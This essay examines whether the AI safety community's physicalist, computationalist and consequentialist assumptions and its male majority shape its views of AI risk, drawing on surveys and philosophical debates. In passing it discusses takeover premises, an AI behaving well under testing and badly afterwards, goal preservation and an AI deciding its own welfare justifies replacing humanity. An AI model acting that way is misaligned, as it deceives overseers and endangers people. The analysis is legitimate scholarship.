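Nearly all of this research depends on somebody knowing the right answer, or finding it out soon. Centola (2022) notes in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* that research on group problem-solving usually assumes there is a best solution to discover. Research on the wisdom of crowds mostly uses estimation tasks. People can also estimate the chance of human extinction, but researchers can't check after an experiment whose estimate was closest.

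Some of the ways groups improve may not work on questions without known answers. The partisan groups became more accurate because the people who knew more were slower to change their minds. Someone who remembers the unemployment figures has good reason to be stubborn. A researcher who refuses to change a 50% estimate of extinction might know more than colleagues do, or might have built a career on that estimate. If stubbornness is unrelated to accuracy, discussion will still bring people's estimates closer together, but it won't reliably make them more accurate.

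The superforecasters' record also covers mostly short-term questions, many of which had answers within a year. In Tetlock's earlier research on political experts, accuracy fell towards chance for forecasts three to five years ahead. A good record on short-term questions about AI would show that forecasters understand the pace of progress, but not that they can judge how very capable systems would behave or whether people could stop them.

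The findings apply more easily to the question of which dangers a group notices, because researchers can test that without waiting for a catastrophe. They could plant twenty flaws in the safety plan for a new AI system and give it to panels of reviewers. Some panels would consist of people from the AI safety community, and others would include equally experienced lawyers, sociologists or security engineers from outside it. If the mixed panels found more of the flaws, the critics would have direct evidence that the community has a blind spot, and the flaws only those panels found would show where it is.

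## Physicalist and computationalist assumptions

Physicalism and computationalism are common assumptions in the AI safety community. Physicalism is the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Computationalism is the view that thinking is a kind of computation, so a suitably programmed machine could think. If the case for AI risk depends on one of these views and that view is false, the whole community could be wrong about the risk.

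### How common the assumptions are

The 2023 LessWrong census had no question about physicalism itself, but it included questions about related beliefs. The median respondent gave a probability of 0.5% to anything supernatural and 1% to God. The means were higher, at 8.6% and 10.6%, because a small number of believers gave high probabilities. These answers don't prove that respondents are physicalists, since a person can reject gods and ghosts and still think that conscious experience is more than physical. In a more direct but informal LessWrong poll about consciousness, most people who answered thought that physics was complete, which leaves no causal role for a non-physical mind.

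Professional philosophers are far more divided. *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports a survey from late 2020, which 1,785 philosophers completed, 23% of those invited. The table gives the most common answers, counting people who only leaned towards a view.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is the mind physical? | Yes 51.9%, no 32.1% |
| Does God exist? | No 66.9%, yes 18.9% |
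| What is consciousness? | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3% |
| Would you survive if a digital emulation replaced your brain? | No 54.2%, yes 27.5% |
| Are any current AI systems conscious? | No 82.4%, yes 3.4% |
| Will any future AI systems be conscious? | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |

Dualism holds that consciousness is not physical, and identity theory holds that it is brain activity. Functionalism defines mental states by what they do, regardless of what they are made of, so it is the closest of these theories to computationalism. Only a third of philosophers favoured functionalism, so a community that took computationalism for granted would be assuming something most philosophers do not accept.

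Nearly 80% of the philosophers were men, and most worked in the same analytic tradition. People alike in sex, education and intellectual background can therefore still disagree about minds, so something else must explain LessWrong's agreement. Yudkowsky argues at length in his essays that minds are physical, and 38% of the 2023 respondents had read all or nearly all of the essays. The essays may have persuaded these readers or attracted people who already agreed.

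No survey seems to have asked alignment researchers what they believe about consciousness. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of the public and of AI researchers in general, notes that little is known about even AI researchers' views.

People who follow AI may also overestimate how many philosophers share their assumptions. For a question in Pablo's (2019) *PhilPapers survey mini-series*, 59 users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that about 53% of philosophers would accept that some future AI systems will be conscious. The actual figure was 39%. However, Metaculus users are not a sample of the safety community, and philosophers' views are hard to predict on many subjects.

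### What the argument for catastrophe needs

The argument that AI could cause a catastrophe has three main premises:

1. Machines can match or surpass people at solving most kinds of problems.
2. The goals of such machines need not be ours.
3. Such machines could gain decisive power, enough that people could no longer stop them.

If all three are true, machines with harmful goals could gain the power to achieve them, which would make a catastrophe possible. Judging how likely it is requires further estimates.

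**Problem-solving.** The first premise does not require physicalism. If consciousness is not physical but the brain solves problems by ordinary physical means, a machine could solve the same problems without being conscious. The premise is threatened only by a stronger dualism, in which a non-physical mind controls the brain and no machine could do the mind's part. Physicalism does not establish the premise either. A galaxy is physical, but nobody can build one, and a physicalist may think that nobody can build a machine with human intelligence.

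Computationalism gives the premise more support, because it implies that the right program could do whatever thinking does. But the premise could be true even if computationalism is false. Engineers might build machines that solve problems by a process quite unlike thought, or machines that are not computers in the ordinary sense.

The second premise, about goals, requires neither physicalism nor computationalism. A machine has a goal in this sense if it reliably steers towards some outcome and works around obstacles. It doesn't have to want anything, and a heat-seeking missile pursues an aircraft without doing so. The premise would be false if great intelligence guaranteed good behaviour, but whether it does is mainly a question about ethics. Someone who believes that conscience comes from an immortal soul has an extra reason to expect machines to lack a conscience, and some religious bodies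 warn about AI.

The third premise, about power, depends on computer security, weapons, economics and how much control people hand over to machines. It doesn't depend on any claim about minds, since even a virus, which has no mind, can kill millions.

Physicalism and computationalism therefore mainly affect confidence in the first premise. If that is right, LessWrong users who believe in God should worry about AI roughly as much as other users who know the arguments equally well. The census organiser could check this by comparing the two groups' answers, but the result would be imprecise because there are few believers.

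### Ability without consciousness

Much of the confusion about these premises comes from equating the ability to do what a mind does with being conscious. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a critical study of how people evaluate AI, describes the lines between general AI, superintelligence and artificial consciousness as fluid. According to the study, advocates of AGI say that conscious machines are so obviously coming that humanity must deal with the existential risk now. Some advocates may argue this way, but none of the three premises mentions consciousness.

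In the best-known version of the argument for AI risk, Bostrom defined superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. He took no position on whether such a system would have conscious experience, as Müller and Cannon note in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of reasoning about AI risk, found four speakers who argued that superintelligent AI need not be conscious or resemble a human mind. They saw this difference as a reason for fear, because people would struggle to understand or predict such a system.

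*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes consciousness from situational awareness, the ability of an AI system to recognise its own circumstances. A system that can tell when developers are testing it could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. This danger does not depend on whether the system is conscious, and researchers can study the behaviour without resolving that question.

### Chalmers's version

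The philosopher David Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, so his interest in superintelligence does not come from strict physicalism. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. A blogger at Rationally Speaking (2009) had complained that Chalmers refused to define these terms in an earlier talk.

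Chalmers argues that AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of AI, and AI++ within decades of AI+. He assumes at each step that nothing intervenes, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop the research.

He gives two main arguments for the first step. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and the emulation will behave intelligently. This argument nearly assumes physicalism, at least about the processes that control behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too. This argument requires only that evolution worked by natural processes that people can reproduce, without depending on extraordinary luck.

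To avoid disputes about consciousness, Chalmers measures intelligence entirely by a system's behaviour. A machine that produced apparently superintelligent work would transform the world whether or not it had any inner life. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it needs one ability that machines can use to create successors with more of it. Programming is a plausible example. If a program can write another that is better at programming, and that one can do the same, programming ability could grow explosively. Other abilities would also grow if they are closely enough related to programming, which might be true of scientific reasoning but is less likely for wisdom.

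The weakest point is the assumption that each improvement leads to another of similar size. If every generation were 10% more capable than the last, the fiftieth would be more than 100 times as capable as the starting point. But Chalmers also considers gains that halve each time, to 5%, then 2.5% and so on. In that case the total improvement would never exceed about 21%. Which case is more realistic depends on how hard AI research becomes, and a dualist and a physicalist could agree about that.

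Chalmers concluded only that superintelligence will exist. He thought it might cure every disease or end the human race, so his argument supports the premise about problem-solving but leaves the other two open.

### Objections to machine intelligence

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, and he follows the rules to write replies so good that they think he speaks the language. He still understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In Bourget and Chalmers's survey, 67.1% of philosophers agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, and 17.8% thought it does.

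Searle's Chinese room argument, if sound, is a serious problem for computationalism, but it barely weakens the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. The room in his thought experiment gives correct answers without understanding them. If its rulebook produced correct instructions for making a nerve agent, the poison would work whether or not the room understood the instructions.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that human skill does not consist of following explicit rules. An experienced driver responds to the road without consulting a list of instructions, and no programmer could write down everything the driver knows. This was a good criticism of the AI of his day, which relied heavily on handwritten rules. Chalmers replies that Dreyfus allowed for other mechanisms, such as networks of simple units that learn. Current language models are networks of this kind, so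 the original criticism does not apply to them.

*Measuring the Machine* quotes a related claim by Browning and LeCun that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, however long it is trained. They may be right, but developers can also train systems on images, video and the results of the systems' own actions, so the objection applies only to one method of building AI.

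The physicist Roger Penrose, like the philosopher J. R. Lucas before him, based his objection on a theorem of Kurt Gödel. For any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic, there is a true statement that the rules cannot prove. Mathematicians can apparently see that this statement is true, so Penrose concluded that their minds do not work by such rules. The usual reply is that they can see this only if they know the rules are consistent, and people have no such guarantee about their own reasoning. Penrose thought that the brain relied on unusual quantum processes but still considered it a physical mechanism, so Chalmers argues that engineers might build machines that use the same processes. A machine also doesn't need perfect mathematical insight to be dangerous.

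*Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) makes the most ambitious case, arguing that AGI is mathematically impossible. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human intelligence is a capability of the brain and nervous system, which form a complex dynamic system, and that nobody can model such systems mathematically in a way that lets them run on a computer. They even say that no machine could match the cognitive performance of a crow, according to the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022). Saba's review of the book, also titled *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), calls its argument perhaps the strongest ever made against AI of this kind.

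In their book, Landgrebe and Smith reject the first premise without appealing to a soul or non-physical consciousness. Someone could therefore accept physicalism and still reject that premise, which counts against the idea that the community's physicalism makes its fears inevitable.

Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they show only that the task is impossible in practice with current mathematics. Even if a brain cannot be modelled, they must also show that no machine could do what a brain does by other means. Evolution produced intelligence without a mathematical model of it, and engineers built aircraft without an exact model of a bird.

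Simon (2023), another reviewer, says the book's argument depends on its claim about modelling complex systems, and reports that Landgrebe and Smith infer from this claim that machines will not master human language. Language models now converse fluently on most subjects, and their developers did not need to model the brain to achieve this. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that fluency is not mastery, and success with language doesn't prove that machines can reach general intelligence. But it weakens the inference that machines cannot do what brains do because we cannot model the brain.

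An AI system may also be dangerous without having general intelligence. One philosopher accepted the book's case against AGI but rejected its title, because the capabilities of technology are not the only question. A system that was excellent at hacking and persuasion but incompetent at raising children could still gain a great deal of power.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon accept versions of the premises but argue that they cannot be combined, because they rely on different senses of "intelligence". The claim that AI could escape human control seems to require general intelligence, meaning the full range of human mental abilities at a higher level. The claim that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal a system already has.

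They illustrate the problem with a machine built to win at Go. If it thinks only about the board, it is harmless, however well it plays. It becomes dangerous only if it notices that it can't win while switched off, or that killing its opponents would improve its chances. But they argue that a machine that can think this broadly should also be able to ask whether winning at Go matters more than human lives. People reflect on their goals and sometimes change them, so a far more intelligent machine should be able to as well.

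Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, but says it would need a standard by which to judge them. If a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considered protecting ecosystems instead, it would still judge both options by the number of paperclips they produce. Changing goals would usually produce fewer, so the machine would keep its goal, even if it understood human morality perfectly.

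He allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy the machine unless it adopted a new goal, and promise to preserve 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. The machine would then change its goal to preserve the paperclips.

Häggström's reply works well for a machine that judges everything by one fixed goal, but real systems may not have one. He admits that people may have no final goals at all, and a machine that had picked up many conflicting tendencies in training might revise them in ways that are hard to foresee. Still, the possibility of moral improvement is not enough to refute the second premise, which is only that a machine's goals *need not* be ours. Müller and Cannon would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent machine would come to value human lives.

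Moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts, might help them do this, and Häggström leaves that issue open. In the 2020 survey, 62.1% of the philosophers favoured moral realism. A superintelligent machine might discover the moral facts and act on them, but it might also discover them without caring about them. Philosophers split almost evenly, 41.0% to 39.3%, on whether moral judgment motivates by itself. The facts might also be unwelcome. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they do not endorse that conclusion.

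They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. They therefore object to only one route to catastrophe, and they say they may be wrong about that.

The community has paid some attention to such critics. Müller and Cannon's paper appeared on LessWrong in a post titled *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, which invited readers to find mistakes. The reviewer in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* looked for the best book-length argument against AI doom and chose Landgrebe and Smith's. Members can therefore easily find objections based on rival premises, but these examples don't show how many members read them or whether a largely physicalist readership judges them fairly.

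### Uploading, simulation and digital minds

Computationalism has more influence on what members think would count as a good future. One example is mind uploading, which means copying the structure of a person's brain into a computer and running the copy. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) expects that people who want to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems will probably have to give up their biological brains. Uploading might let humanity keep pace with AI if the copy would be the same person, but otherwise it would kill the person and leave a convincing imitation. More than half of the philosophers surveyed thought the original person would die, and many of them would presumably regard uploading as a terrible response to AI risk.

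The assumption also affects how likely people think it is that they live in a computer simulation. In the 2023 LessWrong census, the median probability was 10%, and a quarter of respondents gave 40% or more. The usual argument is that advanced civilisations might simulate many histories like ours. If there were nine simulated histories for every original one, nine-tenths of the people with experiences like ours would be simulated. The argument works only if simulated people have experiences. Someone who thinks no computation can be conscious can conclude from their own consciousness that they are not a computation.

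Whether machines can be conscious also determines whether people could harm them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) argues that AI systems that can suffer can also be wronged, and that a conscious system might be distressed by threats to its existence or by being a mere tool. Saad (2024) observes in *In Search of a Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* that many people think the possibility of AI consciousness depends on whether consciousness is closely linked to biology. A community of computationalists may notice the danger of mass suffering among digital minds when others dismiss it, in which case their shared assumption widens the range of risks they consider. If the assumption is false, however, people could spend money or give up safeguards to protect machines that feel nothing.

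Beliefs about machine consciousness could create a risk of human extinction. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) argues for building AI that is provably not conscious, because an AI that believed it was conscious might decide that its own well-being outweighed everyone else's and that morality permitted or required it to replace humanity. The paper accepts that other alignment problems would remain, since a machine could still kill people in pursuit of a goal unrelated to its own welfare.

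Computationalism can make replacement by machines seem either less bad or worse. Suppose a flourishing human future is worth 100 units, a future of conscious machines 50, and a future without any experience nothing. A person who is 80% sure that the machines would be conscious expects the future after a takeover to be worth 40, a loss of 60. A person who is certain that machines cannot be conscious expects to lose all 100. But if computers can be conscious, a future under human control could also contain vast numbers of happy digital people. If this raised its value to 1,000 units, the first person would expect a future under human control to be worth 820 (80% of 1,000 plus 20% of 100). A takeover would still leave a future worth 40, so the expected loss would be 780.

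## Consequentialist ethics and the priority given to extinction risk

How bad human extinction would be depends on moral theory and on which beings can be conscious. A consequentialist who counts every future life may think extinction far worse than any disaster from which people could recover. Consequentialism is much more common in the AI safety community than among philosophers, so it might explain why the community prioritizes extinction risk over other harms. But some strong reasons to prevent extinction do not depend on consequentialism, and no moral theory can show how likely AI is to cause it.

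### How common consequentialism is

In the 2011 LessWrong survey, 62.4% of respondents accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. The share was 60.0% in *2014 Survey Results*, 61.7% in *2022 Survey Results* and 63.9% in the 2023 census, so it has hardly changed, although the number of respondents has varied greatly.

Effective altruists are even more consequentialist. Dullaghan (2019) reports in *EA Survey 2019 Series* that 80.7% of respondents identified with consequentialism, especially utilitarianism, which judges outcomes by the well-being they contain. Men leaned towards consequentialism more than women did.

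Professional philosophers are divided between consequentialism and its two main rivals. Deontology holds that people have duties, such as not killing, that can forbid an act even when it would produce the best outcome. Virtue ethics starts from what a person of good character would do. The philosophers surveyed could choose more than one answer, so the last row of the table, which draws on PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, counts only those who chose a single theory.

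| Survey | Consequentialism | Deontology | Virtue ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| LessWrong 2014 | 60.0% | 3.3% | 10.0% |
| LessWrong 2022 | 61.7% | 5.6% | 14.4% |
| LessWrong 2023 | 63.9% | 5.5% | 16.2% |
| Philosophers 2020, all answers | 30.6% | 32.1% | 37.0% |
| Philosophers 2020, single answers only | 21.4% | 19.7% | 25.0% |

The gap between LessWrong users and effective altruists may come partly from the surveys' wording. The EA Survey offered four preset answers, while 14.5% of the 2023 LessWrong respondents chose "other" or gave no answer. Excluding them would raise the consequentialist share on LessWrong to about 75%. Neither survey shows exactly what respondents meant. When a reader asked for definitions, Dullaghan declined to say how people had understood the options.

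Most philosophers who reject consequentialism still care about consequences. They disagree with consequentialists mainly about what people may do to bring about a good outcome. In PhilPeople's results, 63.4% of respondents would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 22.0% would push a man off a bridge to stop it. Testing an AI system for dangerous behaviour rarely involves harming one person to save others, so a deontologist could support most safety research without reservation.

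### From future lives to extinction

In 2003 Bostrom argued that utilitarians should put preventing extinction ahead of everything else. He began by estimating how many people could live in the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes our own. It contains roughly 10<sup>13</sup> stars, so if each could support 10<sup>10</sup> people, 10<sup>23</sup> could live there at once. If each life lasts a century, or about 3 × 10<sup>9</sup> seconds, every second of delay in settling the supercluster means the loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers can run conscious minds, the loss is about 10<sup>29</sup> potential lives per second.

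Despite this waste, Bostrom concluded that a utilitarian should accept almost any realistic delay in developing technology if it makes extinction less likely. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of several decades would lose only a minute fraction of the possible future lives, while extinction would lose them all. If the future could last a billion years, reducing the chance of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of a billion.

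Longtermists can make a similar argument without mentioning other galaxies. They hold that a person's well-being matters equally whenever that person lives, that many more people could live in the future than are alive today, and that present choices can affect whether those people exist and how well they live. Suppose a disaster killed 99% of the world's 8 billion people, or 7.92 billion, and the survivors eventually rebuilt civilisation. A disaster that killed everyone would cause only 80 million more deaths, but it would also prevent all later lives. If a trillion people would otherwise have lived, the total loss from the second disaster would be about 127 times the loss from the first.

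Consequentialists can reject this reasoning by giving less weight to benefits the later they arrive, as economists often do. At a discount rate of 1% a year, a life 1,000 years from now counts for about 1/21,000 of a life today. They can also deny that failing to create happy people is a loss, since people who never exist cannot suffer it.

Bostrom considered what would follow from this second position. Extinction would still kill everyone alive, but it would be comparable to other great tragedies, such as world poverty and disease. If technology might also greatly extend the lives of people alive today, they would have a reason to want it soon, because they would die of old age during a long delay. Two consequentialists who agree on every fact about AI could therefore disagree about whether to slow it down.

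### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad has challenged the calculations behind the priority given to extinction risk. His best-known objection is that reducing the risk of extinction is less valuable when that risk is high, because a species that faces great danger in every century probably has a short future.

In his simplest model, each century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and each brings the same chance of extinction, *r*. Humanity gets the value of a century only if it survives it. The expected value of the future is therefore:

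v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries in expectation. Now suppose that people reduce this century's risk by a fraction *f* but leave later risks unchanged. Their chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for the centuries after it, which comes to *v*/*r*. The gain is:

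fr × v/r = fv

Even eliminating all of this century's risk, so that *f* = 1, adds only the value of one century. If the risk is 20% per century, reducing this century's risk by one percentage point removes a twentieth of it, which is worth a twentieth of a century's value.

The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and that the risk will fall sharply if humanity survives it. If each later century carried a risk of only 0.01%, surviving this one would add about 10,000 centuries to humanity's expected future, and reducing this century's risk by one percentage point would add about 100. Thorstad answers that advocates must give good reasons to expect the risk to fall so far and so soon. Settling other planets, for example, would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from hostile machines that could follow them.

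Longtermists can respond that they don't need to be confident in the safer future, because even a 1% chance of it would make a one-point reduction worth about one century in expectation, 20 times as much as in Thorstad's model. But if a small chance of an enormous benefit can outweigh everything else, people could justify almost any project by imagining a large enough benefit.

Thorstad also argues that some calculations assume people will fill whatever space is available, although birth rates have fallen in many countries. This objection is weaker on its own, because a stable population of 10 billion that survived for a million years would still include about 100 trillion lives of a century each.

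Thorstad developed some of this work at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre with close ties to effective altruism. The institute therefore employed at least one critic of the movement's central calculations, although this does not show whether the movement's donors changed their plans in response to his criticism.

### A case based on people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter at all. They use cost-benefit analysis, which governments already apply to areas like road safety. It values a reduction in risk by what people would pay for it. If 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of death, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

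Suppose a policy reduced the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only the 330 million people in the United States, it would save 330,000 lives in expectation. At $10 million a life, that is worth $3.3 trillion:

330,000,000 × 0.001 × $10,000,000 = $3.3 trillion

By the same method, a $10 billion programme would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by about three in a million. The calculation leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born.

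Shulman and Thornley think this argument suits democratic governments better than the longtermist one. Many voters do not believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Shulman and Thornley also object that the longtermist argument would justify imposing extreme sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in risk. The philosopher Toby Ord, a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, disagrees. He thinks many moral views would treat wiping out humanity as especially terrible and worth great efforts to avoid, partly because of what people owe to past generations.

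Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one. If they are right, the choice between these moral views makes little difference to policy. One difference concerns refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation. These would do little for most people alive today but might matter greatly to later generations.

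Someone who dislikes weighing lives against money could instead object that reckless AI development violates people's rights. A company that builds a system with a 5% chance of killing everyone exposes billions of people to lethal danger without their consent. It is wrong to point a revolver with one loaded chamber at a stranger and pull the trigger, even if the gun does not fire, and even if the stranger is offered a share of the winnings from a bet on the outcome.

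A duty not to endanger people applies most directly to those who create the danger. A deontologist might therefore want strict laws for AI companies but see no obligation to give up a career in medicine for alignment research. They might also consider AI more urgent than an equally probable asteroid strike, because some people are imposing the risk from AI on others.

### What moral theory leaves open

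None of these arguments shows how likely AI is to cause extinction. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would mean removing a hundredth of it if the risk is 10%, and all of it if the risk is 0.1%. If the risk is 0.01%, no policy could achieve a reduction that large, and eliminating the risk would be worth at most $330 billion to Americans.

The argument from rights also depends on the probability of harm. Drivers and airlines expose other people to a small chance of death, and few people think they must stop. A ban on every risk imposed without consent would forbid most of ordinary life, so a deontologist must decide which risks are too large and then determine whether the risk from AI is one of them.

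Shulman and Thornley take their main estimates from Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 10% for AI and 3% for engineered pandemics. They add his estimate of a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which they assume would kill at least 5 billion people. If the three dangers are independent, the chance that at least one occurs is:

1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

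This comes to about 1.85% a decade if spread evenly over ten decades. After allowing for survivors and deaths from other causes, they conclude that an average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a disaster in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

Replacing Ord's 10% for AI with 1% would lower the average American's risk to about 0.5%, still around five times the risk from cars. So even if Ord greatly overestimated the risk from AI, there would still be a case for preventing catastrophes in general, though not for putting AI first. His figure for AI is the product of two judgments, a 50% chance of human-level AI within about a century and a 20% chance that it would lead to existential catastrophe.

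The origin of these estimates matters if the community shares a bias. Ord helped found effective altruism, and Shulman advised Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Shulman and Thornley also cite estimates from outside the movement, but removing the community's influence from the numbers is harder than removing longtermism from the argument.

Longtermist ethics could also give people less reason to correct their estimates. If the future might contain trillions of lives, a person may decide to work on AI whether the chance of catastrophe is 10% or 1%, and see little point in finding out which is closer. In Shulman and Thornley's approach, that difference could decide whether an expensive programme is worth funding. Longtermists still need good estimates to choose between dangers, since someone who thinks engineered pandemics are more likely than AI to end humanity should probably work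 on pandemics.

### Whether ethics drives priorities

*EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization* (Pedersen and Moss, 2025) offers the best evidence on whether effective altruists' moral views affect what they work on. About 1,850 people rated each cause on a five-point scale, from deserving no resources to being the top priority. AI risk and global health tied for first, with about 70% of respondents rating each a top or near-top priority. AI risk was the top priority for 35% and global health for 30%.

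Respondents also rated their agreement with eight statements. Those who agreed that the effect of our actions on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good tended to give AI risk higher ratings. So did those who were comfortable with projects that are unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if they did, those willing to risk having no impact at all, and those who believed that most future value will come from digital minds. These associations were moderate. *EA Survey Cause Prioritization* reports that in the 2022 survey, the same four views predicted quite well whether people favoured longtermist causes over others.

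The 2024 results do not fit the theory that concern for future generations explains the community's interest in extinction. If it did, longtermists should also rate preventing engineered pandemics and nuclear war higher, but agreement with the eight statements had little relationship to those ratings. Longtermists may prioritize AI because they think it is the most likely cause of extinction, or because people who enjoy abstract arguments find both longtermism and AI risk persuasive. Respondents who rated AI highly were also more likely to reject deferring to mainstream experts, so outsiders may find it harder to correct their mistakes.

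None of the eight statements was about consequentialism itself. Consequentialism also poorly explains changes in the community's priorities, because it has stayed about equally common on LessWrong since 2011. In 2014, 16.2% of LessWrong respondents chose "unfriendly AI" in a question about types of global catastrophic risk, while 20.6% chose an engineered pandemic. By 2023, the census organiser was asking whether it had been good for the site to become "extremely heavy" in alignment content. Among effective altruists, AI's average rating rose between 2022 and 2024, while agreement with longtermism fell slightly.

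How involved people were in the effective altruism movement predicted their priorities better than their age, gender, ethnicity or student status did, as Ballan notes in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary of Pedersen and Moss's survey results. Highly engaged respondents would give 38.9% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 29.6% to causes that help people in the near term. Less engaged respondents would give 29.7% to longtermist causes and 45.8% to near-term ones. Men would give slightly more than others to longtermist causes.

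This pattern could reflect selection, influence or both. Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization* reports that 42% of respondents had changed their main cause since joining, and that 54% of these had moved towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. That is about 23% of the whole sample. But some may have changed because of new evidence rather than the community's influence, and people who disliked the movement's direction may have left before the survey.

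### Lukewarm or divided

By contrast, AE Studio described the roughly 250 effective altruists in its 2024 survey as lukewarm about longtermism. It based this mainly on two results. About 35% disagreed that the movement's shift towards longtermist causes was positive, while 30% agreed. About 45% rejected making these causes the movement's main focus, while 25% supported it.

David Moss of Rethink Priorities replied that the movement was divided. Answers to his organisation's question about the long-term future formed two clusters, one for and one against, and highly engaged people were more favourable. The more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority. He also objected to AE Studio's question about how "promising" each cause was, because a respondent could call every cause promising without saying which should get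 more money.

AE Studio replied that its results had a single peak and leaned slightly negative, so "divided" did not describe them. It also pointed out that Moss's comparison used different questions and partly older data. But it conceded that Rethink Priorities' larger samples and questions about resources were a better guide to action.

Moss has the stronger case about which causes committed members favour, because he examined several groups of them separately and found the same pattern. AE Studio's question about the shift measures a different opinion, since a person can work on AI and still think that effective altruism has neglected global poverty. Moss agreed that a significant minority thought the movement had gone too far towards AI and existential risk. On either account, effective altruists are far less uniform about longtermism than about consequentialism.

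### How other people judge extinction

In 2019 Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested whether the public shares the longtermist view of extinction. They asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed most of humanity but allowed recovery, and one that killed everyone. Nearly everyone would rank extinction last, so the researchers asked which difference people considered greater, the one between no catastrophe and near-extinction or the one between near-extinction and extinction.

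Only about 23% of British participants in the basic version chose the second difference, as a longtermist would. Most therefore saw extinction as terrible mainly because of the deaths it would involve. A large majority of a separate sample, recruited through effective altruist and existential-risk groups, chose the second difference, so the community's moral judgment about extinction is unusual.

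However, the public's answers varied greatly with how the scenario was described. About half of participants gave the longtermist answer when reminded to consider the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told that humanity would otherwise go on to enjoy a wonderful future. Nearly half did when the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them, which removed the immediate deaths from the comparison.

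Some of the difference between the community and the public may therefore come from how often people think about the distant future. The participants may have followed the researchers' hints, and people who give an answer on a questionnaire may not change careers because of it. But if most people reach the longtermist judgment after hearing a good future described, the community could be noticing a loss that others overlook. The public also agreed, even without these prompts, that humanity should prevent extinction.

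## The shortage of women and the gender gap in views of AI risk

In most public surveys, women are more worried about AI than men are, yet the community most worried about an AI catastrophe is mostly male. Both can be true partly because the surveys mainly measure general unease, while the community formed around concern about catastrophe. The gap is still a problem for critics who think the community exaggerates the risk because it is mostly male, since adding women might make it more worried.

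### What men and women fear

McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*. They asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Among the public, 55% of women and 46% of men were more concerned than excited. Experts were much less likely to give that answer, but the gap between the sexes was slightly wider, at 24% of women and 11% of men.

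Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI* (2026) uses a newer survey of 5,119 American adults. The table combines some of its results with the experts' answers from 2024.

| Answer | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| **US adults, February 2026** | | |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years will be positive | 22% | 11% |
| AI's effect on society over 20 years will be negative | 36% | 43% |
| AI's effect on them personally will be positive | 29% | 17% |
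| AI's effect on them personally will be negative | 27% | 33% |
| AI is advancing too quickly | 58% | 68% |
| **US AI experts, 2024** | | |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be positive | 63% | 36% |
| AI's effect on the US over 20 years will be negative | 12% | 23% |

Among the experts, the gap between men and women is 27 points in the share expecting AI to have a positive effect, but only 11 points in the share expecting a negative one. The second gap is smaller because many women expected good and bad effects in equal measure.

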